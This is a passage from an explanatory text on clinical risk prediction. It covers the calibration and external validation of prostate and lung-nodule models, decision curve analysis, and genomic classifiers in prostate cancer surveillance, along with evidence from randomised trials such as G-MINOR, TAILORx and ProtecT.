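The model's calibration was good at 10 years, when it predicted 343 prostate cancer deaths and 317 occurred. At 15 years it predicted 413, 15% more than the 360 that occurred. It also predicted too few deaths from other causes, 751 instead of 806. These errors nearly cancelled out, so it predicted 1,165 deaths in total against an actual 1,166. But a man choosing between surgery and monitoring needs to know how that total divides between prostate cancer and other causes, and the model somewhat overestimated the share from cancer.

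### What goes wrong in a new population

The English test was easy because the men came from the same region and period as those used to build the model. External validation tests a model on patients from somewhere else. PREDICT *Prostate* kept its c-index of 0.84 in 2,546 men from Singapore, but their median follow-up was only 5.1 years and just 133 had died of prostate cancer. *Comparative performance and external validation of the multivariable PREDICT Prostate tool* (Thurtle, Bratt and colleagues, 2020) tested the model on the records of 69,206 Swedish men. According to *PREDICT Prostate, a useful tool*, a commentary on that study, calibration remained good even though 53% of the Swedish men were in Grade Group 1, compared with a third of the English cohort.

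Other models have performed poorly on populations unlike those they were built on. In *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020) tested eight models on data from a German lung screening trial. The participants' first scans showed 2,883 nodules, of which 32 (1.1%) were cancer. The table compares the full Brock model with three others built on data from hospital and clinic patients.

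| Model | Source of its patients | c-index in the German trial | Average predicted risk | Cancers predicted (32 occurred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brock | Screening | 0.94 | 1.0% | 29 |
| Mayo Clinic | Clinic | 0.89 | 7.2% | 208 |
| US Veterans Affairs | Clinic | 0.84 | 22.8% | 657 |
| Peking University People's Hospital | Clinic | 0.87 | 26.6% | 767 |

The Peking model had a c-index of 0.87 but predicted 24 times too many cancers. It gave even nodules under 5 mm an average risk of 24.5%, but only one of those 1,820 nodules was cancer.

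The same features can give different probabilities in different groups of people, mainly because the groups differ in their base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome. People who come to a hospital with a lung nodule often have symptoms or a large nodule, so cancer is much more common among them than among people at a screening visit. Suppose that 40% of the nodules in a clinic are cancer, and that a combination of features is three times as common in cancers as in harmless nodules. The features multiply the initial odds of cancer by three, from 40:60 to 120:60, which is a probability of 67%. In a screening programme where 1% of nodules are cancer, the same features raise the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a probability of 2.9%.

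The intercept of a logistic model reflects the clinic's base rate, so the model would return 67% in both places. If the features separate cancers from harmless nodules equally well in both, researchers can correct the model by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old, here −4.19, to the intercept. The patients' ranking would stay the same, because every *x* would move by the same amount.

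Base rates can also change within a single screening programme. In the German trial, 3.0% of the nodules that first appeared on later scans were cancer, nearly three times the share among nodules found on the first scan. None of the eight models, including the Brock model, was well calibrated for these later nodules.

Winter and colleagues tested the Brock model on 7,879 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial in the United States, of which 222 (2.8%) proved to be cancer within two years. The AUC was 0.905, a little below the 0.942 in the original research. To check calibration, they fitted a new logistic regression with the Brock model's *x* as the only predictor. A perfectly calibrated model would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.06), close to ideal, but the intercept was −0.59 (−0.81 to −0.36), so the predictions were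 too high. Applying the fitted slope and intercept lowers the predicted risk for the woman with the 10 mm nodule from 26% to 17%.

A nodule in the American trial was more likely to be cancer than one in the Canadian study, so a lower base rate did not cause the mismatch this time. The patients and their nodules also differed in other ways. Radiologists recorded spiculation in 13.1% of the American nodules and 2.8% of the Canadian ones, while emphysema affected 33% of the American participants and 60% of the Canadians. When Winter and colleagues re-estimated all the weights, the weight for spiculation nearly doubled and the weight for emphysema fell to about zero. Some of the mismatch may also come from the American trial's records, which did not identify with certainty which nodule had led to each diagnosis.

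Correcting the intercept and slope left the AUC unchanged at 0.905. Adding smoking history and revising some of the weights raised it only to 0.914, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers can often recalibrate a model with data from the new population, but to improve how well it ranks patients they usually need better predictors, such as scores based on gene activity. They also have to recalibrate it again wherever patients or scanners differ, which is why Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) titled their paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

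### Choosing a threshold

To use a probability to make a decision, someone must set a threshold for acting on it. For the American nodules, Winter and colleagues used 6.5%, which gave the best combination of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged, 80%) and specificity (the share of harmless nodules left alone, 90%). Because cancer was rare, 82% of the flagged nodules were still harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with investigating a harmless nodule, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures.

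Decision curve analysis does. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006 because discrimination and calibration do not show directly whether a model is worth using. The method starts from the threshold probability, *p*, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. It then calculates the net benefit:

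Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of people flagged who have the outcome (true positives), FP is the number flagged who don't (false positives), and *n* is the total number of people.

At a risk threshold of *p*, the harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive is *p*/(1 − *p*). *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* describes a patient for whom missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure. He should have the procedure if his risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. By the same reasoning, someone with a threshold of 10% considers one missed case as bad as nine unnecessary treatments.

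Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lesions will progress. At a threshold of 10%, a score flags 80 of these and 270 that would have stayed harmless. Its net benefit is 80/1,000 − 270/1,000 × 0.1/0.9, which is 0.08 − 0.03, or 0.05. Treating everyone gives 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 0.1/0.9, which is 0. Treating nobody also gives 0. Using the score is as good as treating 50 dangerous lesions per 1,000 lesions and no harmless ones. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out that net benefit cannot exceed the share of people who have the outcome, so the maximum here is 0.10.

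Treating everyone comes to exactly 0 only because the threshold equals the base rate. The comparison changes at other thresholds. The table assumes the score gives a yes or no, so it flags the same 350 lesions each time.

| Threshold | Unnecessary treatments as bad as one missed case | Net benefit of the score | Net benefit of treating everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.074 | 0.082 | Treat everyone |
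| 5% | 19 | 0.066 | 0.053 | Use the score |
| 10% | 9 | 0.050 | 0 | Use the score |
| 20% | 4 | 0.013 | −0.125 | Use the score |
| 25% | 3 | −0.010 | −0.200 | Treat nobody |

A decision curve plots these values across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. This score is worth using for thresholds between about 3% and 23%. A patient so afraid of cancer that he would accept treatment at a 2% risk should be treated whatever his score, and one who would not accept treatment below a 25% risk can skip the test.

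Poor calibration also lowers net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, the well-calibrated Score A flags only the 200 lesions in its highest group, for a net benefit of 0.062. Score B, which doubles every risk, also flags the middle group, whose real risk is 6%, and its net benefit is 0.053. The Peking model would have done much worse in the German trial. Its high predictions suggest it would have flagged nearly every nodule at that threshold. If it had flagged all of them, its net benefit would have been −0.10, and doctors would have done better to ignore it and investigate nobody.

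Net benefit is most useful when one model ranks patients better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* describes two calculators for the risk of finding prostate cancer on biopsy. Sunnybrook had an AUC of 0.67 but some miscalibration, and PCPT had an AUC of 0.61. A urologist could not tell from those facts alone which to use, but net benefit would put both on the same scale.

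The result of a decision curve still depends on which outcome the researchers count as a true positive. In the worked case, it is a lesion that will progress. For the two biopsy calculators it is any prostate cancer, and for the Brock model it is any lung cancer, so a decision curve for these models would count each overdiagnosis they led to as a benefit.

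## What do genomic classifiers add to the microscope?

A genomic classifier is a score computed from the activity of selected genes in a tumour sample. Tumours with the same Gleason grade can behave very differently, and gene activity may explain some of the difference. Companies sell three such tests for prostate cancer: Decipher, the Genomic Prostate Score (GPS) and Prolaris.

Using genomic classifiers in men with low-grade prostate cancer makes sense only if the scores predict what the cancer will do and add information to the grade, PSA and MRI results doctors already have. The scores also have to work in men under active surveillance, although the developers of Decipher and GPS trained them on men who had surgery.

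### How researchers built Decipher

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into molecules of RNA, so the amount of that RNA in a sample shows how active the gene was. Researchers build a genomic classifier, like a risk calculator, from past patients with known outcomes. Erho, Crisan and colleagues (2013), in *Discovery and Validation of a Prostate Cancer Genomic Classifier*, obtained RNA from 545 archived tumours in prostates that surgeons at the Mayo Clinic had removed between 1987 and 2001. The patients' median follow-up was 16.9 years. Some of the researchers worked for GenomeDx Biosciences, which then made Decipher.

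The cases were 192 men whose PSA rose after surgery and whose scans showed metastases within five years of the rise. The other 353 men were controls. Some had stayed free of disease for at least seven years, and the rest had a PSA rise but no metastases within five years of it.

A chip measured about 1.4 million stretches of RNA, called features, in each tumour. Erho and colleagues set 186 men aside for testing and used the other 359 to narrow down these features.

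| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| Measure RNA in each tumour | about 1.4 million |
| Remove unreliable measurements | about 1.1 million |
| Keep features that differ between cases and controls (p < 0.01) | 18,902 |
| Repeat a regression on 1,000 random resamples of the patients, and keep features that it selects at least 25% of the time | 43 |
| Drop features that contribute little to the final model | 22 |

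Many of the 18,902 features probably had nothing to do with metastasis. If 1.1 million features are tested at a threshold of p < 0.01, about 11,000 would pass by chance. The resampling helps because a chance pattern tends to weaken when the mix of patients changes.

The final model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and classify the result as "case" or "control". The trees' combined results give a score between 0 and 1. Erho and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as high risk. Reports sent to doctors have used three classes: low (below 0.45), intermediate (0.45 to 0.60) and high (above 0.60).

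Developers then lock the score, fixing its features, weights and formula so that every later patient is scored by the same rule. The 186 men set aside were the first test of the finished model.

| Model | AUC in the training group | AUC in the validation group |
|---|---|---|
| Six clinical measurements, including Gleason score and PSA | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Decipher | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 0.91 | 0.74 |

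Decipher lost more of its accuracy in new patients than the clinical model did. A model that picks 22 features from more than a million has far more chances to fit patterns found only in its training patients. Decipher's validation AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.83, so the size of its advantage over the clinical model is uncertain.

The Decipher score was most informative for men with a Gleason score of 7. Of the 97 such men in the validation group, 28 had a high Decipher score, and 14 of them (50%) were cases. Of the 69 with lower Decipher scores, 12 (17%) were cases.

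These percentages are not a new patient's risks, because Erho and colleagues deliberately chose a group in which more than a third of the men were cases. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance of metastasis. *A 22 Gene-expression Assay, Decipher*, an independent appraisal, warns that even the AUC may be biased, because cases and controls differed in important ways. For example, 60% of the cases had a Gleason score of 8 or more, compared with 27% of the controls.

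A locked score can also change when its maker issues a new version. Raizenne and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical Comparison of Decipher 1.0 and 1.1 for Localized Prostate Cancer* that reweighting the genes lowered the median biopsy score from 0.45, at the edge of the intermediate class, to 0.34, well inside the low one, with no change in the tumours. Among 605 men on surveillance, a high score on the new version, but not on the old one, was associated with later high-grade findings. Studies of the two versions therefore evaluate slightly different tests.

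### The Genomic Prostate Score and Prolaris

GPS measures 17 genes and runs from 0 to 100. According to *A Rich Array of Prostate Cancer Molecular Biomarkers*, the developers of GPS began with 732 candidate genes in 441 removed prostates and looked for those that predicted recurrence or metastasis. They then tested the score on 395 needle biopsies. Each 20-point increase was associated with 2.3 times the odds of finding high-grade cancer at surgery.

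Prolaris measures how actively tumour cells are dividing by comparing the activity of 31 genes involved in cell division with that of 15 reference genes. Each extra point on its 10-point scale represents a doubling of activity. *How to Integrate Prostate Cancer Biomarkers in Urology Clinical Practice* describes a 2011 study of men whose doctors found cancer during prostate operations and then monitored it without trying to cure it. The hazard of death from prostate cancer was 2.57 times as high for each extra point.

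Cuzick, Berney and colleagues (2012), in *Prognostic value of a cell cycle progression signature for prostate cancer death*, tested how well Prolaris predicted death from prostate cancer in men whose disease was diagnosed by needle biopsy and managed conservatively. Some of the researchers worked for Myriad Genetics, which makes the test. *Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* gives a hazard ratio of 1.76 for a cohort of this kind after adjusting for clinical measurements. Deaths among men who had no curative treatment are the most direct evidence on whether a tumour is indolent, and neither Decipher nor GPS began with it.

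### What the scores add to grade, PSA and imaging

Boyer, Carpenter and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic Classifiers and Prognosis of Localized Prostate Cancer*, reviewed 39 studies of the three tests for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The studies included more than 10,000 patients. Each test modestly improved on standard clinical schemes for predicting PSA recurrence, metastasis and death from prostate cancer. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low for Decipher and very low for the other two.

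All but two of the studies looked back at existing records, and 34 included men who had their prostates removed. Test makers appear to have sponsored or co-authored 17 of the 39. That leaves fewer independent checks, though it does not make the results wrong.

A genomic score seems to add most when the clinical model it is added to is poor. One study in the review compared all three tests in the same patients. PSA, stage and Grade Group alone predicted metastasis with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Adding GPS raised it to 0.65, Prolaris to 0.73 and Decipher to 0.74. Across all the Decipher studies of metastasis, the AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.88 for clinical measurements alone and from 0.67 to 0.89 with Decipher added.

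There is less evidence on what the scores add to MRI. Press, Jones and colleagues point out in *Association Between a 22-feature Genomic Classifier and Biopsy Gleason Upgrade* that developers validated the tests largely on tissue from before prostate MRI was common. Better imaging may already find some of the dangerous tumours that only a genomic score could once identify.

### Results in men under surveillance

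The training and validation data gave good reason to doubt that Decipher would work as well in low-grade disease. Only 4 of the 129 cases in the training group had a Gleason score of 6 or less, so the model had almost no examples of a low-grade tumour that became dangerous. In the validation group, none of the 18 men with a Gleason score that low had a high Decipher result, although two of them were cases.

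Press and colleagues followed 133 men on surveillance at Yale, all of whom had MRI-guided biopsies. In 43 of them, a later biopsy showed a higher Grade Group, known as upgrading. The odds of upgrading were 1.37 times as high for each extra 0.1 on the Decipher score (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.79), after adjusting for age, MRI findings, the number of cores with cancer and PSA density (PSA divided by prostate volume). Adding Decipher to the clinical model raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

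The standard risk classes worked less well than the continuous score. Upgrading occurred in 29% of men in the low class, 34% in the intermediate class and 50% in the high class, but so few men had high scores that these differences could be due to chance. A cut-off of 0.475 separated the Yale men better, but the researchers chose it using the same men, so it will probably do worse elsewhere.

In *A High Decipher Genomic Risk Score Is Associated with Major Pathological Progression*, Shee, Pace and colleagues (2026) studied a larger cohort from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Of the 486 men on surveillance, 12% had a high Decipher score. These men had twice the hazard of upgrading to Grade Group 3 or above (hazard ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 3.49), after adjustment for CAPRA, a points score based on clinical measurements. They found no association between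 a high Decipher score and upgrading in general. In UroToday's *Integrating Genomic Prognostic and Hallmark Signatures to Predict Outcomes in Active Surveillance* (2026), Shee recommends the test for borderline cases rather than for every low-risk man.

Results for the Genomic Prostate Score (GPS) conflict. *Molecular and Genetic Biomarkers in Prostate Cancer Active Surveillance* cites a study of 131 men in which each 5-point increase in GPS was associated with a 28% higher hazard of upgrading. The Canary Prostate Active Surveillance Study had GPS results for 432 men and a median follow-up of 4.6 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Association of Genomic Prostate Score With Adverse Pathology at Radical Prostatectomy*. It looked for adverse pathology in the 101 men who later had surgery. Once the analysis included PSA density and grade, The Hospitalist reports, the association between GPS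 and adverse pathology was no longer statistically significant (hazard ratio 1.17, p = 0.066). Genomic Health, which sold GPS at the time, helped fund the Canary study.

In June 2026, researchers at Oxford published results for 409 men, of whom 103 were on surveillance. Men with a Genomic Prostate Score of 25 or more had 4.9 times the hazard of surveillance failure, according to CancerNetwork's *Genomic Prostate Score Identifies Biologically Low-Risk Disease* (2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 18.8, so the true increase could be modest or very large.

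The interval is so wide because few men had an event. Among men on surveillance with a low GPS but less favourable clinical features, 88% were free of events at six years. The investigators said their data did not support immediate changes to practice. Mdxhealth, the test's current developer, sounded more confident in its news release, which quoted the lead investigator on "excellent long-term outcomes".

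### Surrogate endpoints

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Most use a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters to the patient, usually because it happens sooner. In the Mayo Clinic data, metastases appeared a median of 5.5 years after surgery, and deaths from prostate cancer came after a median of 10.5 years, longer than most surveillance studies last.

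| Endpoint | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading on a later biopsy | The new sample has a higher grade | The first needles may have missed a tumour that was already there |
| Adverse pathology at surgery | The removed prostate contains high-grade or more advanced cancer | Only men who have surgery contribute, and they may not be typical |
| PSA recurrence | PSA rises again after treatment | Many of these men never develop metastases |
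| Metastasis | The cancer has spread | It takes years to appear, and treatment can delay it |
| Death from prostate cancer | The cancer has killed the patient | Some men die of other causes first |

A score that predicts a surrogate outcome well may still predict death poorly. Erho and colleagues compared the activity of 1.4 million genomic features and found that only 2 differed clearly between men whose PSA had risen without metastases and men who had stayed free of disease. By the same standard, 887 features differed between men with metastases and men with only a PSA rise. A score trained to predict PSA recurrence could therefore miss much of what distinguishes a lethal tumour.

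Upgrading has a different weakness. At Yale, nearly a third of the men moved to a higher grade, although the median interval between biopsies was only 13.6 months. Press and colleagues attribute most of this to sampling error in the first biopsy rather than to tumour growth. A genomic score describes the sampled tissue, so it can predict this kind of upgrading only if that tissue resembles the tumour the needles missed.

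This may also explain the UCSF results. Many small upgrades, such as from Grade Group 1 to 2, may reflect where the needle went or which pathologist read the slide. An upgrade to Grade Group 3 is more likely to mean that the man has a dangerous tumour.

Starting grade can matter more than the genomic score. In UroToday's *Stratifying Risk in Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* (2025), 10.5% of men in Grade Group 1 with low Decipher scores reached the threshold for treatment within five years, compared with 29.4% of those with high scores. In Grade Group 2, 90% reached it even with a low score. Some of the gap between the grade groups may arise because men in Grade Group 2 start closer to the threshold, but a low score clearly did not mean their cancer was equivalent to Grade Group 1.

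### Which core goes to the laboratory, and from whom

A genomic test would be especially valuable if it could use a harmless-looking core to detect a more dangerous tumour elsewhere in the prostate. The Miami Active Surveillance Trial, which enrolled 205 men and repeated their biopsies every year, tested whether this was possible. *Can Genomic Classifiers in Biopsy Cores With Grade Group 1 Cancer Predict* (2025) describes 324 Grade Group 1 cores from the 141 men with usable tissue. The researchers compared cores from prostates with and without higher-grade cancer, using Decipher and approximations of GPS and Prolaris calculated from the same RNA data.

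None of the three scores differed by whether the prostate also contained cancer of Grade Group 2 or above. For Grade Group 3 or above, only the approximate GPS differed (0.24 against 0.10, p = 0.012). That difference disappeared when the researchers used only the largest Grade Group 1 core from each biopsy, which is the one doctors normally send for testing.

The researchers made 12 such comparisons, one for each combination of three scores, two grade thresholds and two ways of choosing the core. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time, so the GPS finding is weak evidence. A trial of this size could also miss a small real difference, but doctors could not rely on a small difference to rule out hidden cancer in an individual man.

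The Mayo Clinic tissue had come from the highest-grade lesion in each removed prostate. A biopsy core comes from wherever the needle went, so the same score may be measuring a less important tumour. *Prediction Analysis of Microarray of 50 genes (PAM50) classifier validated for predicting prostate cancer progression* (2026), another analysis of the Miami trial, used the highest-grade core from each biopsy and had a more encouraging result. It sorted 128 of the men into three molecular subtypes. After two years, 34% of the men with the luminal B subtype were still free of grade progression, compared with 63% and 68% in the other two groups. This analysis used a different genomic signature and predicted the results of later biopsies rather than cancer already present, so it doesn't contradict the negative result.

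Doctors may also order a test mainly for men whose cancer already worries them, which would raise the rate of upgrading among those tested. Other men drop out because their biopsies contain too little cancer to analyse, as happened when Oderda, Francia di Celle and colleagues studied Prolaris in *Role of Cell-Cycle Proliferation Test, Triple Hit Phenotype, and TMPRSS2-ERG Expression*. Men with very small tumours are probably the most likely to drop out, and their cancer is also the most likely to be indolent.

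### Scores computed from biopsy slides

Machine-learning models can also compute a risk score from digital images of the slides that pathologists already use for grading, so no extra tissue is needed. Khandekar, Muhammad and colleagues, in *Evaluation of AI-based and Genomic Prognostic Markers*, tested one such score, PATHOMIQ_PRAD, in 147 men from the Miami trial. Men above its cut-off had 2.74 times the hazard of grade progression (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 4.95). In the 106 men who also had Decipher results, the slide score still predicted progression after adjustment for Decipher, but the confidence interval nearly included 1 (hazard ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 3.65). The evidence is a conference abstract, and PATHOMIQ, the company that makes the score, helped fund the work and employed some of the researchers. The endpoint also favours image-based methods, because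 a model that detects a few borderline glands may be predicting that the next pathologist will assign Grade Group 2, which is easier than predicting who will die.

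## Does acting on a risk class help patients?

A grade, a risk calculator or a genomic score can rank patients accurately without helping them. Doctors may already be treating the right patients without it, they may ignore the result, or the treatment may not work. Researchers therefore need a different kind of study to find out whether a test helps patients than to find out whether it predicts outcomes.

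### Three levels of evidence

Evaluators of medical tests look for evidence at three levels. Analytical validity means the laboratory measures what it is meant to measure and gets the same result from the same sample. Clinical validity, which includes discrimination and calibration, means the result predicts the outcome. Clinical utility means patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't.

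A laboratory can check analytical validity by running one tumour sample twice. Researchers can check clinical validity with archived tissue and old records, as the developers of Decipher did. Testing clinical utility usually requires a randomised trial, because doctors who order a test tend to differ from doctors who don't, and their patients tend to differ too.

A trial of whether acting on a risk score saves lives has to be large, because only patients whose treatment changes can benefit. Suppose a score changes the treatment of 10 in every 100 men tested, and the new treatment cuts those men's risk of death from 10% to 5%. The test then prevents one death for every 200 men tested. If the 10 men had a risk of only 2% and treatment halved it, the test would prevent one death per 1,000. A trial with a few hundred patients can show whether doctors act on a score, but is unlikely to show whether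 the score saves lives.

### Genomic scores in randomised trials

After surgery to remove a cancerous prostate, some men have adjuvant treatment, which is radiotherapy or hormone therapy given before any sign that the cancer has returned. Decipher's makers market the test partly as a guide to who should have this treatment. *Tissue-Based Biomarkers for the Risk Stratification of Men* pointed out that nobody had validated the test's clinical utility prospectively.

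Researchers in Michigan did so in a trial called G-MINOR. *Impact of Gene Expression Classifier Testing on Adjuvant Treatment Following Radical Prostatectomy* (2025) reports results for 338 men who had almost no PSA in their blood after surgery, but whose tumours had grown beyond the prostate or reached the cut edge of the tissue. The researchers randomised centres instead of patients. Each centre had a random sequence of three-month periods, and its doctors received Decipher results in only some of them. Doctors and patients received CAPRA-S scores, the version of CAPRA for men who have had surgery, in every period, so the trial tested what Decipher adds to CAPRA-S.

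Eighteen months after surgery, 9.7% of men in the Decipher periods had received adjuvant treatment, compared with 8.7% in the other periods, a difference of 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −7.6 to 9.6). Doctors responded to the scores, as the odds of adjuvant treatment were 6.9 times as high for men with a high score as for men with a low score (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 26). The test may have moved treatment from some men to others without changing the total, but the trial was too small to establish this.

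The two groups reported similar urinary and sexual function. Too few men have had a recurrence or died for researchers to tell whether Decipher improved control of the cancer. The laboratory also tested the men in the comparison group but withheld the results, so researchers may be able to tell later by comparing high-scoring men whose doctors knew the score with high-scoring men whose doctors did not.

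Doctors also seem to have treated patients differently inside the trial. In *Understanding randomized controlled trial generalizability through an embedded molecular diagnostics trial*, Lewicki, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) matched the 338 men in the trial with 1,014 similar patients who had surgery at the same centres but did not take part. Two years after surgery, 84% of the trial patients had received no further treatment, compared with 74% of the others. Among men with high Decipher scores, the figures were 76% and 44%.

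G-MINOR may therefore understate how strongly a high score affects treatment in ordinary practice. But doctors outside the trial chose whom to test, and may have chosen men they were already inclined to treat. Men who had surgery before the trial began also had treatment sooner than the trial patients, so which men agreed to join does not fully explain the gap. One of the researchers works for Veracyte, which sells Decipher.

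ENACT tested the Genomic Prostate Score earlier, just after diagnosis. In *Impact of genomic testing on urologists' treatment preference*, Carbunaru, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe 200 men at three Chicago hospitals whose cancers were low-risk enough for active surveillance. Of these men, 70% were Black. The researchers randomly assigned 104 men to have the test and 96 to have standard counselling alone. Ten urologists recorded their preferred treatment for each man before his first visit after the biopsy and again before his second, when the scores were available.

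At the second visit, the urologists preferred surgery or radiotherapy for 29.3% of the tested men and 14.1% of the untested men (p = 0.01). Earlier studies had found that genomic testing led more men to choose surveillance, but most of those studies took place in well-resourced academic centres or enrolled mainly white patients.

The urologists' initial preferences probably explain part of the result. Before anyone had a score, they already preferred monitoring for 173 of the 200 men, so worrying scores could change many more preferences than reassuring ones could. Among these 173 men, the average score was 37.8 when the urologist switched to treatment and 25.9 when the urologist did not. Whether the switches were mistakes depends on how many of the men involved had a dangerous tumour, which a survey of preferences like ENACT cannot show.

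A larger trial, G-MAJOR, is still running. According to Montefiore Einstein's *Genomics in Michigan to AdJust Outcomes in Prostate canceR (G-MAJOR)*, it covers men with Grade Group 2 cancer, or Grade Group 1 cancer in more than two biopsy cores. All receive a risk estimate from a calculator, and a randomly chosen group also receives a score from Decipher, Prolaris or the Genomic Prostate Score. The trial began in November 2020. In February 2026, the investigators cut the target from 900 men to 800 because enrolment had slowed, and they expect to finish the main data collection in March 2028.

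### A score that spared women chemotherapy

The strongest evidence that a genomic score can safely spare patients treatment comes from breast cancer. Oncotype DX measures 21 genes in a tumour and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. In the TAILORx trial, researchers used this score to decide which women with early breast cancer could go without chemotherapy. *The clinician's perspective on the 21-gene assay in early breast cancer* describes the design of the trial, which enrolled 10,273 women whose tumours had hormone receptors, lacked the HER2 protein and had not reached the lymph nodes.

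Women who scored 10 or less had hormone therapy alone, and women who scored 26 or more had chemotherapy as well. The researchers randomised the 6,711 women in between (69% of the total) to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer*, an Ontario guideline, gives their nine-year results.

| Result at nine years, scores 11 to 25 | Hormone therapy alone | Hormone therapy and chemotherapy |
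|---|---|---|
| Free of distant recurrence | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Alive and free of invasive disease | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Alive | 93.9% | 93.8% |

*Biomarkers in breast cancer 2024* reports a hazard ratio of 1.08 for invasive disease or death without chemotherapy (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.24). Chemotherapy might therefore prevent a few recurrences, but for most women in this range the benefit is small at best.

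Women aged 50 or under were an exception. Chemotherapy lowered their rate of distant recurrence by 1.6 percentage points at scores of 16 to 20 and by 6.5 points at scores of 21 to 25, so a single threshold for everyone would have left some of them undertreated.

TAILORx gives a clearer answer than G-MINOR because it randomised treatment among women within a range of scores. G-MINOR randomised access to the score and left treatment to the doctors, so its result depends on what they chose. But TAILORx does not show that chemotherapy works better at high scores, because every woman who scored 26 or more was meant to have it. The evidence for that claim comes from later reanalyses of older trials. The Ontario guideline rates the certainty of the evidence for Oncotype DX as low overall.

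### How active surveillance works

Active surveillance is the usual alternative to treatment for a low-risk prostate cancer, and doctors still aim to cure the tumour if it starts to look dangerous. Watchful waiting is less intensive and suits men who are too old or ill to benefit from a cure. Doctors treat any symptoms that appear.

Pekala, Bergengren and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active surveillance should be considered for select men with Grade Group 2* that surveillance is the recommended option for men with Grade Group 1 prostate cancer without other signs of higher risk. *Long-term Outcomes Among Men Undergoing Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer in Sweden* is a register study of 16,177 men on surveillance. Their median age at diagnosis was 67, and 93% had low-risk or very low-risk cancer.

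Doctors disagree about surveillance for Grade Group 2 prostate cancer. Pekala and colleagues would offer it to selected men. Gandaglia, Leni and colleagues object in *Active surveillance should not be routinely considered in ISUP grade group 2* (2023) that no randomised trial has compared it with surgery or radiotherapy in that group.

A typical schedule starts with an MRI scan and a repeat biopsy within about a year of diagnosis, mainly to look for tumours that the first biopsy missed. The man then has a PSA test every six months or so and another biopsy every few years. A rising PSA level or a new abnormality on MRI usually leads to an earlier biopsy. A higher grade on that biopsy is the main reason for starting treatment, although some men ask for treatment without a higher grade.

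Programmes vary in how often they repeat the tests and in how large a change triggers treatment. A low trigger can bring back much of the treatment that surveillance was meant to avoid. *Termination rates and histological reclassification of active surveillance patients* describes 130 men on surveillance in the German PREFERE trial. After a median of 18.8 months, 73 (56%) had stopped surveillance. In 56 of the 73, a repeat biopsy had changed the classification of the cancer. Some of these men then had their prostates removed, and none of the prostates contained cancer of Grade Group 3 or above. The repeat biopsies had mostly found slightly higher grades, and it isn't clear that these men needed surgery so soon.

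Other men leave surveillance for no medical reason. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of the evidence, puts their share at up to 9% after five years. It also reports extremely low rates of metastasis and death from prostate cancer among low-risk men on surveillance who were followed for up to 15 years.

### Monitoring compared with immediate treatment

The British ProtecT trial compared monitoring with immediate treatment. Between 1999 and 2009, doctors gave PSA tests to 82,429 men aged 50 to 69. Of those with cancer confined to the prostate, 1,643 agreed to be randomly assigned to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the results after a median follow-up of 15 years in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*.

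| Result | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Developed metastases | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Started long-term hormone therapy | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |

The difference in deaths from prostate cancer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). About 22% of the men had died by then, nearly all of them from something else. At the end of follow-up, 133 men in the monitoring group (24%) were alive and had never been treated for their cancer.

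However, about twice as many men in the monitoring group developed metastases. Some of them may still die of prostate cancer, so the gap in deaths could widen with longer follow-up. Monitoring in ProtecT relied mainly on PSA tests, without the MRI scans and scheduled biopsies that are now common, and more than a third of the men had intermediate-risk or high-risk disease. A man in Grade Group 1 who starts surveillance today therefore probably faces a smaller risk than the monitored men in ProtecT did.

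The COMET trial addressed a similar question about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct in the breast but have not broken out of it. Some cases become invasive cancer and many never do, but surgeons usually remove them all. In *Active Monitoring With or Without Endocrine Therapy for Low-Risk Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*, Hwang, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) reported on 957 American women aged 40 or over who had low- or intermediate-grade DCIS with hormone receptors. The researchers assigned 473 women to surgery, with or without radiotherapy, and 484 to regular examinations and breast imaging.

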